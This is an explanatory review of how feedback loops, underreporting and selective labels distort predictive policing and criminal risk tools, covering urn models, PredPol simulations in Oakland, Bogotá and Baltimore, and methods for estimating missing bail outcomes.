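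When the data include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents, because patrol locations do not affect the reports in their model. They also give more weight to reports from the district the officer did not visit. These changes are meant to make each district's records grow at its true rate wherever the officer goes.

The second-ball rule works only for two districts. With three districts of equal crime and patrol shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, multiplying each district's share by the combined share of the other two gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the most heavily patrolled district would still add the most records. Inverse-probability weighting works for any number of districts, but a city with hundreds of them would have very small visit probabilities and therefore very large weights. Ensign and colleagues expect their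 solution to extend to more regions but acknowledge that small probabilities may cause technical difficulties.

Both methods also work only if every district has some chance of being patrolled and the department knows that chance. A department that always sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted rates gives the others no chance, and reweighting cannot recover crimes that no officer was there to see. To use either method, the department would have to assign some patrols at random.

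The correction also does not account for uneven detection. If districts A and B have equal crime, but officers notice half of the crimes in A and a quarter of those in B, the corrected urn will eventually assign two-thirds of the patrols to A, because it allocates patrols in proportion to discovered crime.

### Tests with data from Oakland

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model using police records and estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for Oakland, California. They chose the two districts with the most recorded incidents and one other district at random. They used the police records to set the starting number of balls and the drug use estimates to set the true crime rates.

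| District | Starting records | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most records | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The busiest district had 87 times as many records as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. The correct share of patrols for the busiest district would be 56.7% when paired with the second district and 61.0% when paired with the random one. In the pairing with the random district, an officer assigned according to the starting records would go there only about one day in 88.

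Each pairing was simulated 1,000 times over 1,000 days. With discovered incidents alone, the busiest district in both pairings eventually received 100% of patrols. With discovered and reported incidents weighted equally, the error was smaller, but the shares still settled at the wrong level. The limiting formula gives the busiest district about 60% of patrols in the first pairing and 66% in the second. With the correction, the shares appeared to converge to the correct values, both with and without reported incidents.

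In these tests, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, so old records gradually dropped out. Half the starting balls are gone after about 70 days, and almost none are left after 1,000. All the patrols still went to the busiest district. By then almost every record in the urn dated from after the forecasts began, so outdated data could no longer be the cause. The new records came from patrols directed by earlier forecasts, and they reproduced the same pattern.

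Ensign and colleagues found similar results without fading, and fading can speed up the process. In an urn that keeps every ball, each new ball changes the shares less than the one before. When balls disappear, the total stops growing, so new discoveries continue to have a large effect. Fading can also remove a district from the data completely. If only discovered incidents count and a district's last ball disappears, the officer never goes back, so no new ball can replace it. Ensign and colleagues knew of no theorem for an urn with fading, so the evidence on fading comes from simulation.

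### Repairing PredPol from the outside

The urn is much simpler than commercial software, so Ensign and colleagues also tested an implementation of PredPol's forecasting model. It estimates the crime rate in region *r* at time *t* as

*λ*<sub>*r*</sub>(*t*) = *μ*<sub>*r*</sub> + Σ *θω* e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>,

where the sum covers every past incident in the region and *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time of incident *i*. The first term, *μ*<sub>*r*</sub>, is the region's background rate. The sum is the aftershock effect, in which *ω* sets how fast each increase fades and *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one incident sets off. If *θ* were 0.2 and *ω* were 0.1 per day, a burglary would immediately raise the predicted rate by 0.02 crimes a day, and this increase would halve about every seven days.

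The formula does not distinguish reported incidents from discovered ones, which matters less for earthquakes than for crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the writer Haskins's observation that seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens, but police patrols cannot be everywhere.

On each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a rate for each of two Oakland districts. The simulation then sent the officer to one of them at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate. Ensign and colleagues ran this year-long simulation 300 times for each pair of districts. The share of patrols each district received varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct value. Adding a large number of reported incidents did not remove the problem.

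The repair filters the data that goes into the software without changing the software. If PredPol gives the visited district 70% of the total predicted rate, that day's discovered incidents have a 30% chance of entering the training data. With this filter, the patrol shares fluctuated noisily around 56.7% and 61.0%.

The training window was 180 days, so after the first half of the year the training data contained no incidents from before the simulation. As in the urn with fading, discarding old records did not prevent the error, but filtering new ones largely did.

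These results may exaggerate the problem for PredPol as police used it. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, the software, later renamed Geolitica, predicted property crime in boxes roughly 500 feet across. The Oakland tests used drug crime, and records of drug crime depend much more on what patrols discover than records of burglaries and car thefts, which victims often report. The tests also assigned patrols at random, which the repair requires, instead of always sending them to the areas with the highest predictions.

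### When risk changes over time

Ensign and colleagues assume that crime rates never change. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) drop this assumption. Their model covers inspections in general, so it could apply to tax audits or building safety as well as policing. A place switches at random between high risk and low risk, and the inspector cannot see which it is. Offences happen only when the risk is high, and the inspector learns of an offence only by monitoring when it happens.

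They compare three inspectors. One ignores all data and relies on an estimate of how often the place is at high risk. Another updates this estimate after each inspection, but inspects only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost. A third also considers how the information from each inspection will help with later decisions.

In the long run, the inspector who uses data short-sightedly does no better than the one who ignores it. If monitoring is worthwhile on average, the short-sighted inspector cuts back only when the expected harm has fallen to the cost of monitoring, so cutting back brings no overall gain. If monitoring is not worthwhile on average, the short-sighted inspector eventually stops, receives no more data, and cannot notice when the risk returns. The third inspector does better by continuing to monitor part of the time even when a place looks safe.

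The result strengthens the case for keeping some patrols in every district. A force could in principle explore for a while and then stop if crime rates were fixed, but it keeps needing new information when they change. Che and colleagues also find that continued monitoring can deter offences if potential offenders cannot see the inspector's data. If they can see it, they offend when monitoring is low, and all three inspectors do equally well.

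### Repeated assessments of one person

Laufer applies the Pólya urn to a person's history instead of a city's. At each assessment, a court or parole officer classifies the person as high or low risk. A high-risk classification makes another one more likely, for example through the effects of a curfew. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chance of a high-risk classification at assessment *i*, and let *X*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the person receives one and 0 otherwise. The chance changes according to the rule

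*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*−1</sub> × *i*/(*i* + 1) + *X*<sub>*i*−1</sub> × 1/(*i* + 1).

Suppose everyone starts with a 50% chance of being classified as high-risk. One high-risk classification raises that chance to 67%, and one low-risk classification lowers it to 33%. By the hundredth assessment, a single result changes it by less than one percentage point, so early decisions matter most. The rule is mathematically identical to an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, so people who begin with the same risk can end up anywhere between 0% and 100%.

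How far they spread depends on how much each decision affects a person's life. Laufer represents this by *k*, the number of balls added after each draw, which does not have to be a whole number.

| Balls added (*k*) | Chance after one high-risk classification | Long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | Beta(10, 10): most people stay fairly close to 50% |
| 1 | 67% | Beta(1, 1): every value is equally likely |
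| 10 | 92% | Beta(0.1, 0.1): about four in five people end below 10% or above 90% |

With *k* = 10, a single early decision, made by pure chance in the model, largely determines how the system treats someone from then on. Laufer describes the results as purely theoretical, and nobody has measured *k* for a real court. The model also leaves out much that would limit the spread. People tend to commit fewer crimes as they grow older, and some never return to court. The order of past events makes no difference in the urn, but some tools give more weight to recent ones. Laufer notes that the PSA considers whether a person missed a court date in the past two years.

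In the undergraduate thesis *Compounding Injustice* (2019), Laufer shows that a person's expected risk after any number of assessments equals their starting risk. Feedback therefore preserves the average gap between groups, though it can change differences between individuals. If one racial group starts with an average risk of 60% and another with 40%, the gap stays at 20 percentage points on average.

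The gap does widen if the tool adds a small bias at every assessment. Laufer adds a weight of 0.01 that raises Black people's risk and lowers white people's each time, and finds that the two groups' risks move towards 100% and 0%. If both groups start at 50%, the average gap under this rule is about 10 percentage points after ten updates and 39 after fifty. Few people would have fifty assessments, but even ten would turn a bias too small for most studies to detect into a considerable difference.

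The model also assumes that punishment increases later contact with the courts. To test this, Laufer analysed 6,215 cases from Philadelphia's Court of Common Pleas in 2011. Each extra day in a person's maximum sentence was associated with about 0.13 more days of new prison sentences by two years after release, controlling for risk factors and the severity of the offence. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug offence, the figure was 0.09. Judges may have known things that the data did not include, such as juvenile records, so the longer sentences may not have caused the later ones. Earlier research on whether prison increases offending is mixed.

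Even if the Philadelphia estimate is causal, it suggests only moderate compounding. If every extra day led to 0.13 more days, and each of those led to another 0.13, the total would level off at about 0.15 extra days for each original one. This would still harm the people concerned, but it is far from the extreme outcomes of the urn with *k* = 10.

Laufer's strongest criticism concerns how researchers validate these tools. They typically follow people for a year or two after release and check whether those with higher scores are rearrested more often. In the urn model, a tool would pass this test even if everyone had started out identical, because earlier classifications would by then have made some people riskier than others.

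## Outcomes that are missing or changed because of the decision

Validation studies of the kind Laufer criticises are also affected by selective labels, because researchers can follow only the defendants whom a judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, points out that the cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases.

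*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, puts the problem in one equation. Let *D* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. Let *Y*\* be 1 if the defendant would have the outcome after release, such as a rearrest, and 0 otherwise. The records contain only

*Y* = *D* × *Y*\*.

*Y* is the true outcome for released defendants, but it is always 0 for detained defendants, regardless of what they would have done if released. A developer therefore needs *D* to tell a real 0 from a missing outcome.

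### A thousand defendants

Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants a year. If released, half would have a 10% risk of rearrest and half a 40% risk, so the true average risk is 25%. At first, judges release 80% of each half. After the county adopts a tool, they release 95% of the lower-risk half and 40% of the higher-risk half.

| | Released before the tool | Expected rearrests | Released with the tool | Expected rearrests |
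|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 400 | 40 | 475 | 47.5 |
| Higher-risk half | 400 | 160 | 200 | 80 |
| Everyone released | 800 | 200 (25%) | 675 | 127.5 (18.9%) |

The observed rearrest rate falls from 25% to 18.9%, although nobody's risk has changed. There are fewer rearrests only because the county now jails 325 people instead of 200. If the county published the rate alone, readers might think the tool had lowered defendants' risk.

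The observed rates within the two halves are still 10% and 40%. A developer whose data include the feature that separates the halves, such as prior convictions, can fit a new model to the released defendants and get both rates right. Without that feature, the new model would give everyone a score of 18.9%, which is too low on average.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, published in 2021, gives the general condition. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova assume that

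E(*Y*\* | *X*) = E(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1),

where *X* is the set of recorded features. In words, released people have the same average risk as everyone else with the same features. A developer can then fit a model to released defendants and use its predictions to estimate how a tool would perform on the whole population, including people in jail.

The condition is useful only if judges release at least some people with each combination of features. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, argues that this requirement is often not met, because experts decide by predicting the outcome, and some cases have almost no chance of a favourable decision. A tool can remove even that chance, as Louisiana's parole rule does for prisoners whose scores are too high.

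The 10% and 40% rates are also lost if a database counts missing outcomes as good ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies this practice in medicine, where researchers often treat untested patients as healthy. If the county counted its jailed defendants as "no rearrest", the higher-risk half's rearrest rate would appear to be 32% before the tool (160 out of 500) and 16% afterwards (80 out of 500). A developer would conclude that the group's risk had halved, but the rate would have fallen only because judges released half as many of its members.

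### Facts that the judge saw and the file lacks

Judges know things that the data do not include. A defendant's employer may come to the hearing, or the defendant may threaten a witness in the courtroom. If judges use such facts well, the people they release are safer than others with the same file.

Suppose the higher-risk half of the county consists of 250 people with a steady home life and a 20% risk, and 250 others with a 60% risk. The average risk is still 40%. The records do not include home life, but judges can see it, and they release the steadier people first. If they release 400 of the 500, they choose all 250 steadier people and 150 others, and the observed rate is 35%. If the tool leads them to release only 200, all 200 come from the steadier group, and the observed rate is 20%.

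The same private knowledge causes an error of 5 percentage points before the tool is introduced and 20 points afterward. A developer who retrained the model on the newer data would give everyone in that half a score of 20%. If judges trusted that score and released 475 of the 500, the model would predict about 95 rearrests, and the actual number would be nearly twice that. The outcomes of the new releases would reveal the error, but only after the county had acted on the score.

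Judges might instead use private impressions unrelated to risk. The released defendants would then be typical of those with the same file, and the observed rate would be about right. More data of the same kind cannot show which situation a county is in, because the detained defendants' outcomes are missing in both.

When judges use private knowledge well, a bail model's predictions are too low. In the police searches that Rambachan and Roth analysed, predictions are too high because officers choose to search people who seem guilty.

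De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' judgement. If many experts would consistently refuse a case, the developer assumes the outcome would have been bad. For bail, this would mean recording a rearrest for defendants whom nearly every judge would detain. The method relies on the experts being right when they agree. If a county's judges all overestimated the risk of homeless defendants, for example, the developer would turn their mistake into training labels.

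### When the decision changes the outcome

Supervision, treatment and reminders can create a different problem by changing outcomes, even if judges release everyone and every outcome is recorded. Suppose the county releases all 1,000 defendants and uses the tool to decide whom to supervise. Officers supervise everyone in the higher-risk half, which lowers that group's rearrest rate from 40% to 25%.

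After the developer first retrains the model, the higher-risk half gets a score of 25%. This is the correct rearrest rate for these people under supervision, but it is easy to misread as their risk without supervision. If the county supervises only people who score above 30%, it will stop supervising the whole half, and their rearrest rate will return to 40%. The county might also conclude that the original tool had exaggerated the risk, when the rate fell because the county supervised people based on the tool's scores.

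An even more effective programme would distort the data more. If supervision lowered the rate to 10%, the two halves would have identical outcomes, and the fitted model would not use the feature that distinguishes them.

Bushway and Smith (2007), in *Sentencing Using Statistical Treatment Rules*, argue that criminal history may have seemed a weak predictor of reoffending only because judges had already made efficient use of the available information. Criminologists had tried for decades to identify high-rate offenders from their criminal histories, with disappointing results that many took to mean serious reoffending is hard to predict. However, the data came from courts where judges were already basing punishments partly on the risk of reoffending.

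A longer sentence can affect later offending by keeping a person off the streets, deterring further crime, or leaving a stigma that makes honest work harder to find. Reuter and Bushway (2007), in *Revisiting Incapacitation*, note that courts do not impose sentences at random, and that researchers need an explicit account of what judges are trying to achieve before they can interpret the effect of any risk factor. Most administrative datasets lack that information. The problem is greatest for people with the most involvement in the system, the same people sentencing tools are supposed to identify.

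Bushway and Smith conclude that researchers must first "undo" the existing sentencing regime by estimating how people would have behaved without it. A factor could have a weak association with reoffending because judges have offset its effect or because it never had much effect. Bushway and Smith show that a low predictive score in sentencing data is poor evidence for either explanation, but they do not establish that reoffending is easy to predict.

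### Predicting the outcome under a specified decision

One response is to specify the decision in the prediction. For example, a developer can estimate the risk of rearrest if the court releases this person without supervision, rather than just the risk of rearrest. If *Y*(*d*) is the outcome that would follow decision *d*, the model estimates E[*Y*(*d*) | *X*] separately for each decision.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes several options for a judge deciding bail, who may release someone without conditions, add supervision or a mandatory programme, set a money bail, or order detention. A single "risk if released" averages over whatever mixture of release conditions the court used in the past, and that average changes when the mixture does.

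Suppose the county releases 400 people from the higher-risk half and supervises 300 of them. If 25% of the supervised people and 40% of the unsupervised people are rearrested, the combined rate is 28.75%, which matches neither group's rate. If the file records who had supervision, a developer can train on the 100 unsupervised people and recover the 40% rate.

Amanda Coston and colleagues developed this approach in a 2020 paper on "counterfactual risk assessments." They used synthetic data and records from child welfare, where officials decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They were mainly concerned with evaluation, because a tool that correctly predicts what will happen without an investigation can look wrong if researchers check it against families whom officials did investigate. Their estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of how officials decide, and it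 can still be accurate if only one of the two models is correct.

According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, the method assumes that past decisions were unconfounded given the recorded features. In the example, this means the 100 people without supervision are otherwise like the 300 with it. If judges had left only their most trusted defendants unsupervised, those 100 might have a rearrest rate of 20%. Supervision would then appear to raise the rate to 25%, even though it lowered it.

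The method also needs enough people who received each decision. Chang and Wiens warn that decisions based on a threshold leave gaps in the data. If the county supervises everyone above a certain score, it has no unsupervised people above that score to learn from. When officials follow a tool closely, the county may therefore lose the evidence it needs to update the tool, unless it deliberately makes some exceptions.

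Liu and colleagues argue that the whole field should treat prediction tools as interventions and judge them by their effects on decisions and outcomes. Under this view, an official with limited supervision places needs to know who is at high risk of missing court and also whose risk supervision would reduce. A defendant whose risk would fall from 40% to 20% with a reminder would benefit more from it than one whose risk would stay at 60%.

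### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes by comparing judges who differ in how readily they release defendants. In many courts, a defendant's judge depends largely on who is on duty that day. If the assignment is close to random, two judges will see similar groups of defendants, even in characteristics that no one recorded. The defendants whom a strict judge detains will then have counterparts among those whom a lenient judge releases.

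Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 are rearrested, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 are rearrested. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 20 additional releases lead to 8 additional rearrests. The defendants whom only the lenient judge would release therefore have a rearrest risk of about 40%, although the strict judge's records contain no rearrest outcomes for such people.

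*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare a model with human judges, through a method called contraction:

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes.
2. Use the model to rank them by risk, and remove the 20 with the highest scores.
3. Count the rearrests among the remaining 70, and compare them with the 10 among the strict judge's 70.

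If only 7 of the 70 defendants the model would release were rearrested, the model would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Contraction can only test a policy of detaining more people than the lenient judge did. It cannot show whether a model could safely release the 10 people whom that judge kept in jail. The model also benefits from the lenient judge's private knowledge, because it ranks only the people left after the judge has detained the 10 he or she found most worrying.

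Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied these ideas to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In one policy simulation, replacing judges' decisions with a model's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in the main results means failure to appear, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law at the time.

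These headline figures require more assumptions than contraction does. The simulated policy releases some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that the files don't record, the gains would be smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues examined this possibility and still found gains, and comparisons between lenient and strict judges support those gains within the range of release rates that real judges used. The results are good evidence that judges misjudged many defendants' risk, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the improvement. They do not show how judges would behave if they saw the scores.

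Later work gave the approach a firmer statistical basis. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Earlier studies had used judges in this way, but typically with linear models. The 2023 paper gives conditions under which comparing judges can identify a prediction rule without assuming a particular mathematical form.

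An instrument of this kind fails if the judge affects defendants in ways other than the release decision. Lenient judges might release more people because they attach supervision to most releases. If the supervision works, their released defendants will have few rearrests. A researcher who uses those rearrests to estimate the risk of a strict judge's detained defendants will underestimate it if the strict judge would have released them without supervision. To avoid this, the researcher needs to know the conditions of each release as well as the decision.

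Methods that compare judges depend on disagreement between them, which prediction tools may also reduce. If every judge followed the same table of scores and recommendations, they would all release the same people, and comparing judges would provide no information about how the people they detained would have behaved if released. When judges ignore the recommendations, the tool has less influence, but their decisions produce better data for its next version.

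A change in sentencing rules can also let researchers observe what people do when they would otherwise have been in prison. Reuter and Bushway describe a study by Owens of Maryland's sentencing guidelines, which counted juvenile records until the age of 25 before 2001 and only until 22 afterwards. The change shortened the sentences of some men aged 23 to 25 by about nine to 18 months. During the time they would otherwise have spent in prison, police arrested them an average of 2.5 times a year. Owens estimated that they committed about 1.5 serious recorded crimes a year, roughly a tenth of the figure suggested by earlier research. The comparison is persuasive because the change had nothing to do with crime rates, but it covers only a small group who were probably at fairly low risk.

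### Ranges instead of single answers

A researcher who trusts none of these assumptions can still calculate how high or low the true rate could be. In the county with the tool, 200 people from the higher-risk half were released and 80 were rearrested, while 300 stayed in jail. The rearrest rate for the whole half would be 80 out of 500, or 16%, if none of those 300 would have been rearrested after release, and 380 out of 500, or 76%, if all of them would have been.

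| | Possible rate before the tool | Possible rate with the tool | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 8% to 28% | 9.5% to 14.5% | 10% |
| Higher-risk half | 32% to 52% | 16% to 76% | 40% |

The tool has made the data more informative about people whom judges usually release and much less informative about those whom they usually detain. The records alone are still enough to prove that the higher-risk half is riskier, but the gap between the two halves' ranges has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1.5.

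Modest assumptions can narrow the range considerably. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* develops ranges for a tool's performance under different limits on how much released and detained people may differ. Suppose the county assumes that jailed defendants are between 1 and 1.5 times as risky as released defendants with the same file. The rate for the higher-risk half must then lie between 40% and 52%. The county must justify the 1.5 limit on other grounds, but a critic can see how the range depends on it.

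Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, get a single answer by assuming more about the form of the model. They use one equation for the judge's decision and another for the outcome, each with a weighted sum of recorded features and an unrecorded influence. The two unrecorded influences may be related, so the model allows for judges who act on signs of danger that are missing from the records. The method estimates each person's chance of release and uses it to correct the outcome equation. It requires the unrecorded influences to be independent of the recorded features, which would not hold if, for instance, judges learned much more from the demeanour of young defendants than from that of older ones. Khan and colleagues applied the method to police stops from the Stanford Open Policing Project.

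Other recent work evaluates the decisions that people make with a tool's help. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for cases where the evaluation data come from the decision system that the tool is meant to improve. They clarify several heuristics already in use and apply their methods to a real criminal justice setting.

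Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that researchers can sometimes compare two rules even when they cannot determine how accurate either is. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each of two groups, and fairness by how similar the rates of each decision are across the groups. They can test whether the current rule could be among the best available trade-offs without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. If it could not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

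This is possible because the same outcomes are missing for both rules. If two bail rules would detain the same 300 people, any mistakes about those people count equally against both, and the difference between the rules depends only on defendants with known outcomes. The general result also covers less obvious cases, but only for these measures of accuracy and fairness. For other measures, Liu and colleagues return to the assumption that released and detained people with the same recorded features have the same risk. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply the result to real cases.

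## Simulations of predictive policing in real cities

Patrols leave gaps in the records, just as judges do. Researchers can work around these gaps by simulating a city, where they know exactly how much crime happens in each place, but only because they chose the amounts. They also decide which crimes enter the records, how a program uses those records to assign patrols, and what the patrols add to the records the next day.

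### Drug arrests in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from an earlier simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), a paper that many later studies respond to. To estimate drug crime without relying on the police, Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up. This gave an estimated number of drug users for each square on a map of the city.

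Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density. Drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records and noted which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Patrols had no effect on the records in this first test, so the disparity came entirely from what police had already recorded.

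In a second test, patrols did affect the records. Each time the algorithm flagged a square, the simulation raised the number of crimes observed there by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares then exceeded the rate elsewhere by more than it had in the first test. The 20% is an assumption, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

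Oakland never tested the forecasts on its streets. In *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, their reply in The Appeal to a critic, Lum and Isaac write that the city had budgeted $158,400 over two years for PredPol. The police cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and raised concerns about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

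### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

PredPol has said its forecasts do not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. The makers of HunchLab, a similar product, said they relied on victims' reports of crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether forecasts built only on victims' reports would avoid the problem.

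One simulation used data from Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce had asked about 10,000 people whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across districts, the share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crime to match each district's population and victimisation rate. They then deleted crimes at random until the number left in each district matched the share that is reported there. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes, using a method similar to PredPol's. Each day, the models picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. The artificial crimes followed the same kind of formula that the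 models used, which gave the forecasts the best possible chance of success. The model trained on all crimes found about the right number of hot spots in every district.

The model trained on reports picked only 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it picked 126% of the true number, or about three squares too many each day. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% reported, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it.

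This simulation has no feedback loop, because patrols neither discover nor prevent crimes. The model received new reports every day for the 189 days of the test, but the new reports had the same gaps as the old ones.

Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This made the predicted number of hot spots in each district more accurate, but the model often picked the wrong squares. For example, if two squares in Usaquén have ten crimes each, victims might by chance report two crimes in one square and none in the other. Dividing by the district's 13% reporting rate then gives estimates of about 15 crimes and zero. A finer correction would need reliable reporting rates for hundreds of small areas. Victim surveys also usually record where people live, which may not be where the crime happened.

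The errors did not simply favour rich districts over poor ones. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, but Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, also had a low reporting rate, at 17%. A much simpler model, which forecast from a weighted average of each square's past crimes, had similar errors, so the PredPol formula did not cause them.

### How much misrecording shifts a forecast

Officers can also distort victims' reports when they write them down. Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, argues that the effect of prejudice depends on whether the officer is dealing with a victim or a suspect. An officer prejudiced against a group may take its members less seriously as victims and record a burglary as trespassing, which makes the neighbourhood look safer and leads to fewer patrols. The same officer may exaggerate the offence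 when a member of the group is the suspect, which leads to more patrols. Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, expects downgrading to be more common than exaggeration because police learn of most crimes from the public.

To find out how much misrecording matters, Brantingham used PredPol's formula to generate a sequence of 620 crimes, deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random, and refitted the model. The estimated background crime rate fell steadily as more crimes were deleted, but it mostly stayed within the range that chance alone produced in unbiased data until about 20% were gone. When Brantingham added false crimes instead, the effect was distinguishable from chance once they exceeded about 5% of the total.

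These thresholds are not safe levels of bias, partly because they depend on the amount of data. With four times as many crimes, the range due to chance would be about half as wide, and a smaller bias would stand out. Chance errors also tend to cancel out over time, but errors from consistently downgrading crimes in one neighbourhood do not. Brantingham points out that a small change in estimated risk could decide whether a place near the cut-off gets extra patrols. The test also spread the errors evenly over time and left out feedback.

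The reporting gaps in Bogotá are far above either threshold. Usaquén has about 60% fewer reports than it would if its victims reported crimes as often as those in a district with a 33% reporting rate.

### Hot spots from random crime

Feedback can create a pattern in crime records even when the first records contain none. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, simulated crimes at random locations on a grid of 1,600 squares, so no square was more dangerous than another in the long run. The simulated police recorded at least a set share, typically 30%, of the crimes in every square, and a larger share where a PredPol-style model predicted more crime.

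Chance differences between squares were enough to start a feedback loop. Recording was visibly uneven by the tenth simulated day, and by day 48 the squares had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one.

The split did not appear when the ordinary recording rate was higher and patrols added less to it. It also disappeared when patrols generated no records, and the model then correctly treated the crimes as random. This second result undermines Chapman and colleagues' main claim, that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop by itself, because the model was the same in both tests and only the effect of patrols on the data had changed.

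The simulation also used far more crime than a real neighbourhood has, with ten crimes a day in every square in one version. When Chapman and colleagues imitated police data from Hackney (which they place in Kent, though it is in London), there were too few crimes for the model to settle, so the results were inconclusive. They also compared British police data with health service data on drug misuse to look for a gap like Oakland's. The overall rates were similar, but the datasets used different boundaries, so local rates could not be compared.

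### Three ways to send patrols in Baltimore

Police forces that give up prediction software still have to decide where to send officers. Many map past crimes and patrol the areas where they are most concentrated, which is called hot spots policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated both approaches in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018, to find out which is fairer.

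The simulations represented hot spots policing with kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth hump on the map at each past crime and adds the humps together, so that crimes close together form a peak. One version used only the past month of crimes. Another used at least a year, making it more comparable with PredPol, which also used the long history but gave recent crimes more weight.

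The simulation treated Baltimore's published crime records as a complete list of real crimes. Each day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019, it placed 40 or 400 officers around the city according to the forecast. If *k* officers were in a neighbourhood, the chance that they would detect a crime there was

1 − 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>,

or 50% for one officer, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. In half the scenarios, residents also reported 40% of all crimes, at the same rate in every neighbourhood. Detected and reported crimes went into the data for the next forecast, and the rest were lost.

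Semsar and colleagues simulated eight scenarios, running each one 20 times. The scenarios combined two sets of crimes (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), two numbers of officers and two reporting rates. They measured accuracy by the share of crimes detected. To assess fairness, they compared the shares of police between neighbourhoods, and between mainly Black and mainly white neighbourhoods. They also divided each neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime, so a neighbourhood with 4% of the officers and 2% of the crime has a ratio of 2.

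PredPol did best on most measures when results were averaged over the 300 days. It was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five scenarios and in the police-to-crime ratio in six. The one-month map divided police most unequally between neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios. The long-memory map usually had the largest racial gaps.

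PredPol's advantage tended to shrink over time. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each gap widened over the simulation.

| Gap that widened | PredPol | One-month map | Long-memory map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 4 | 6 |

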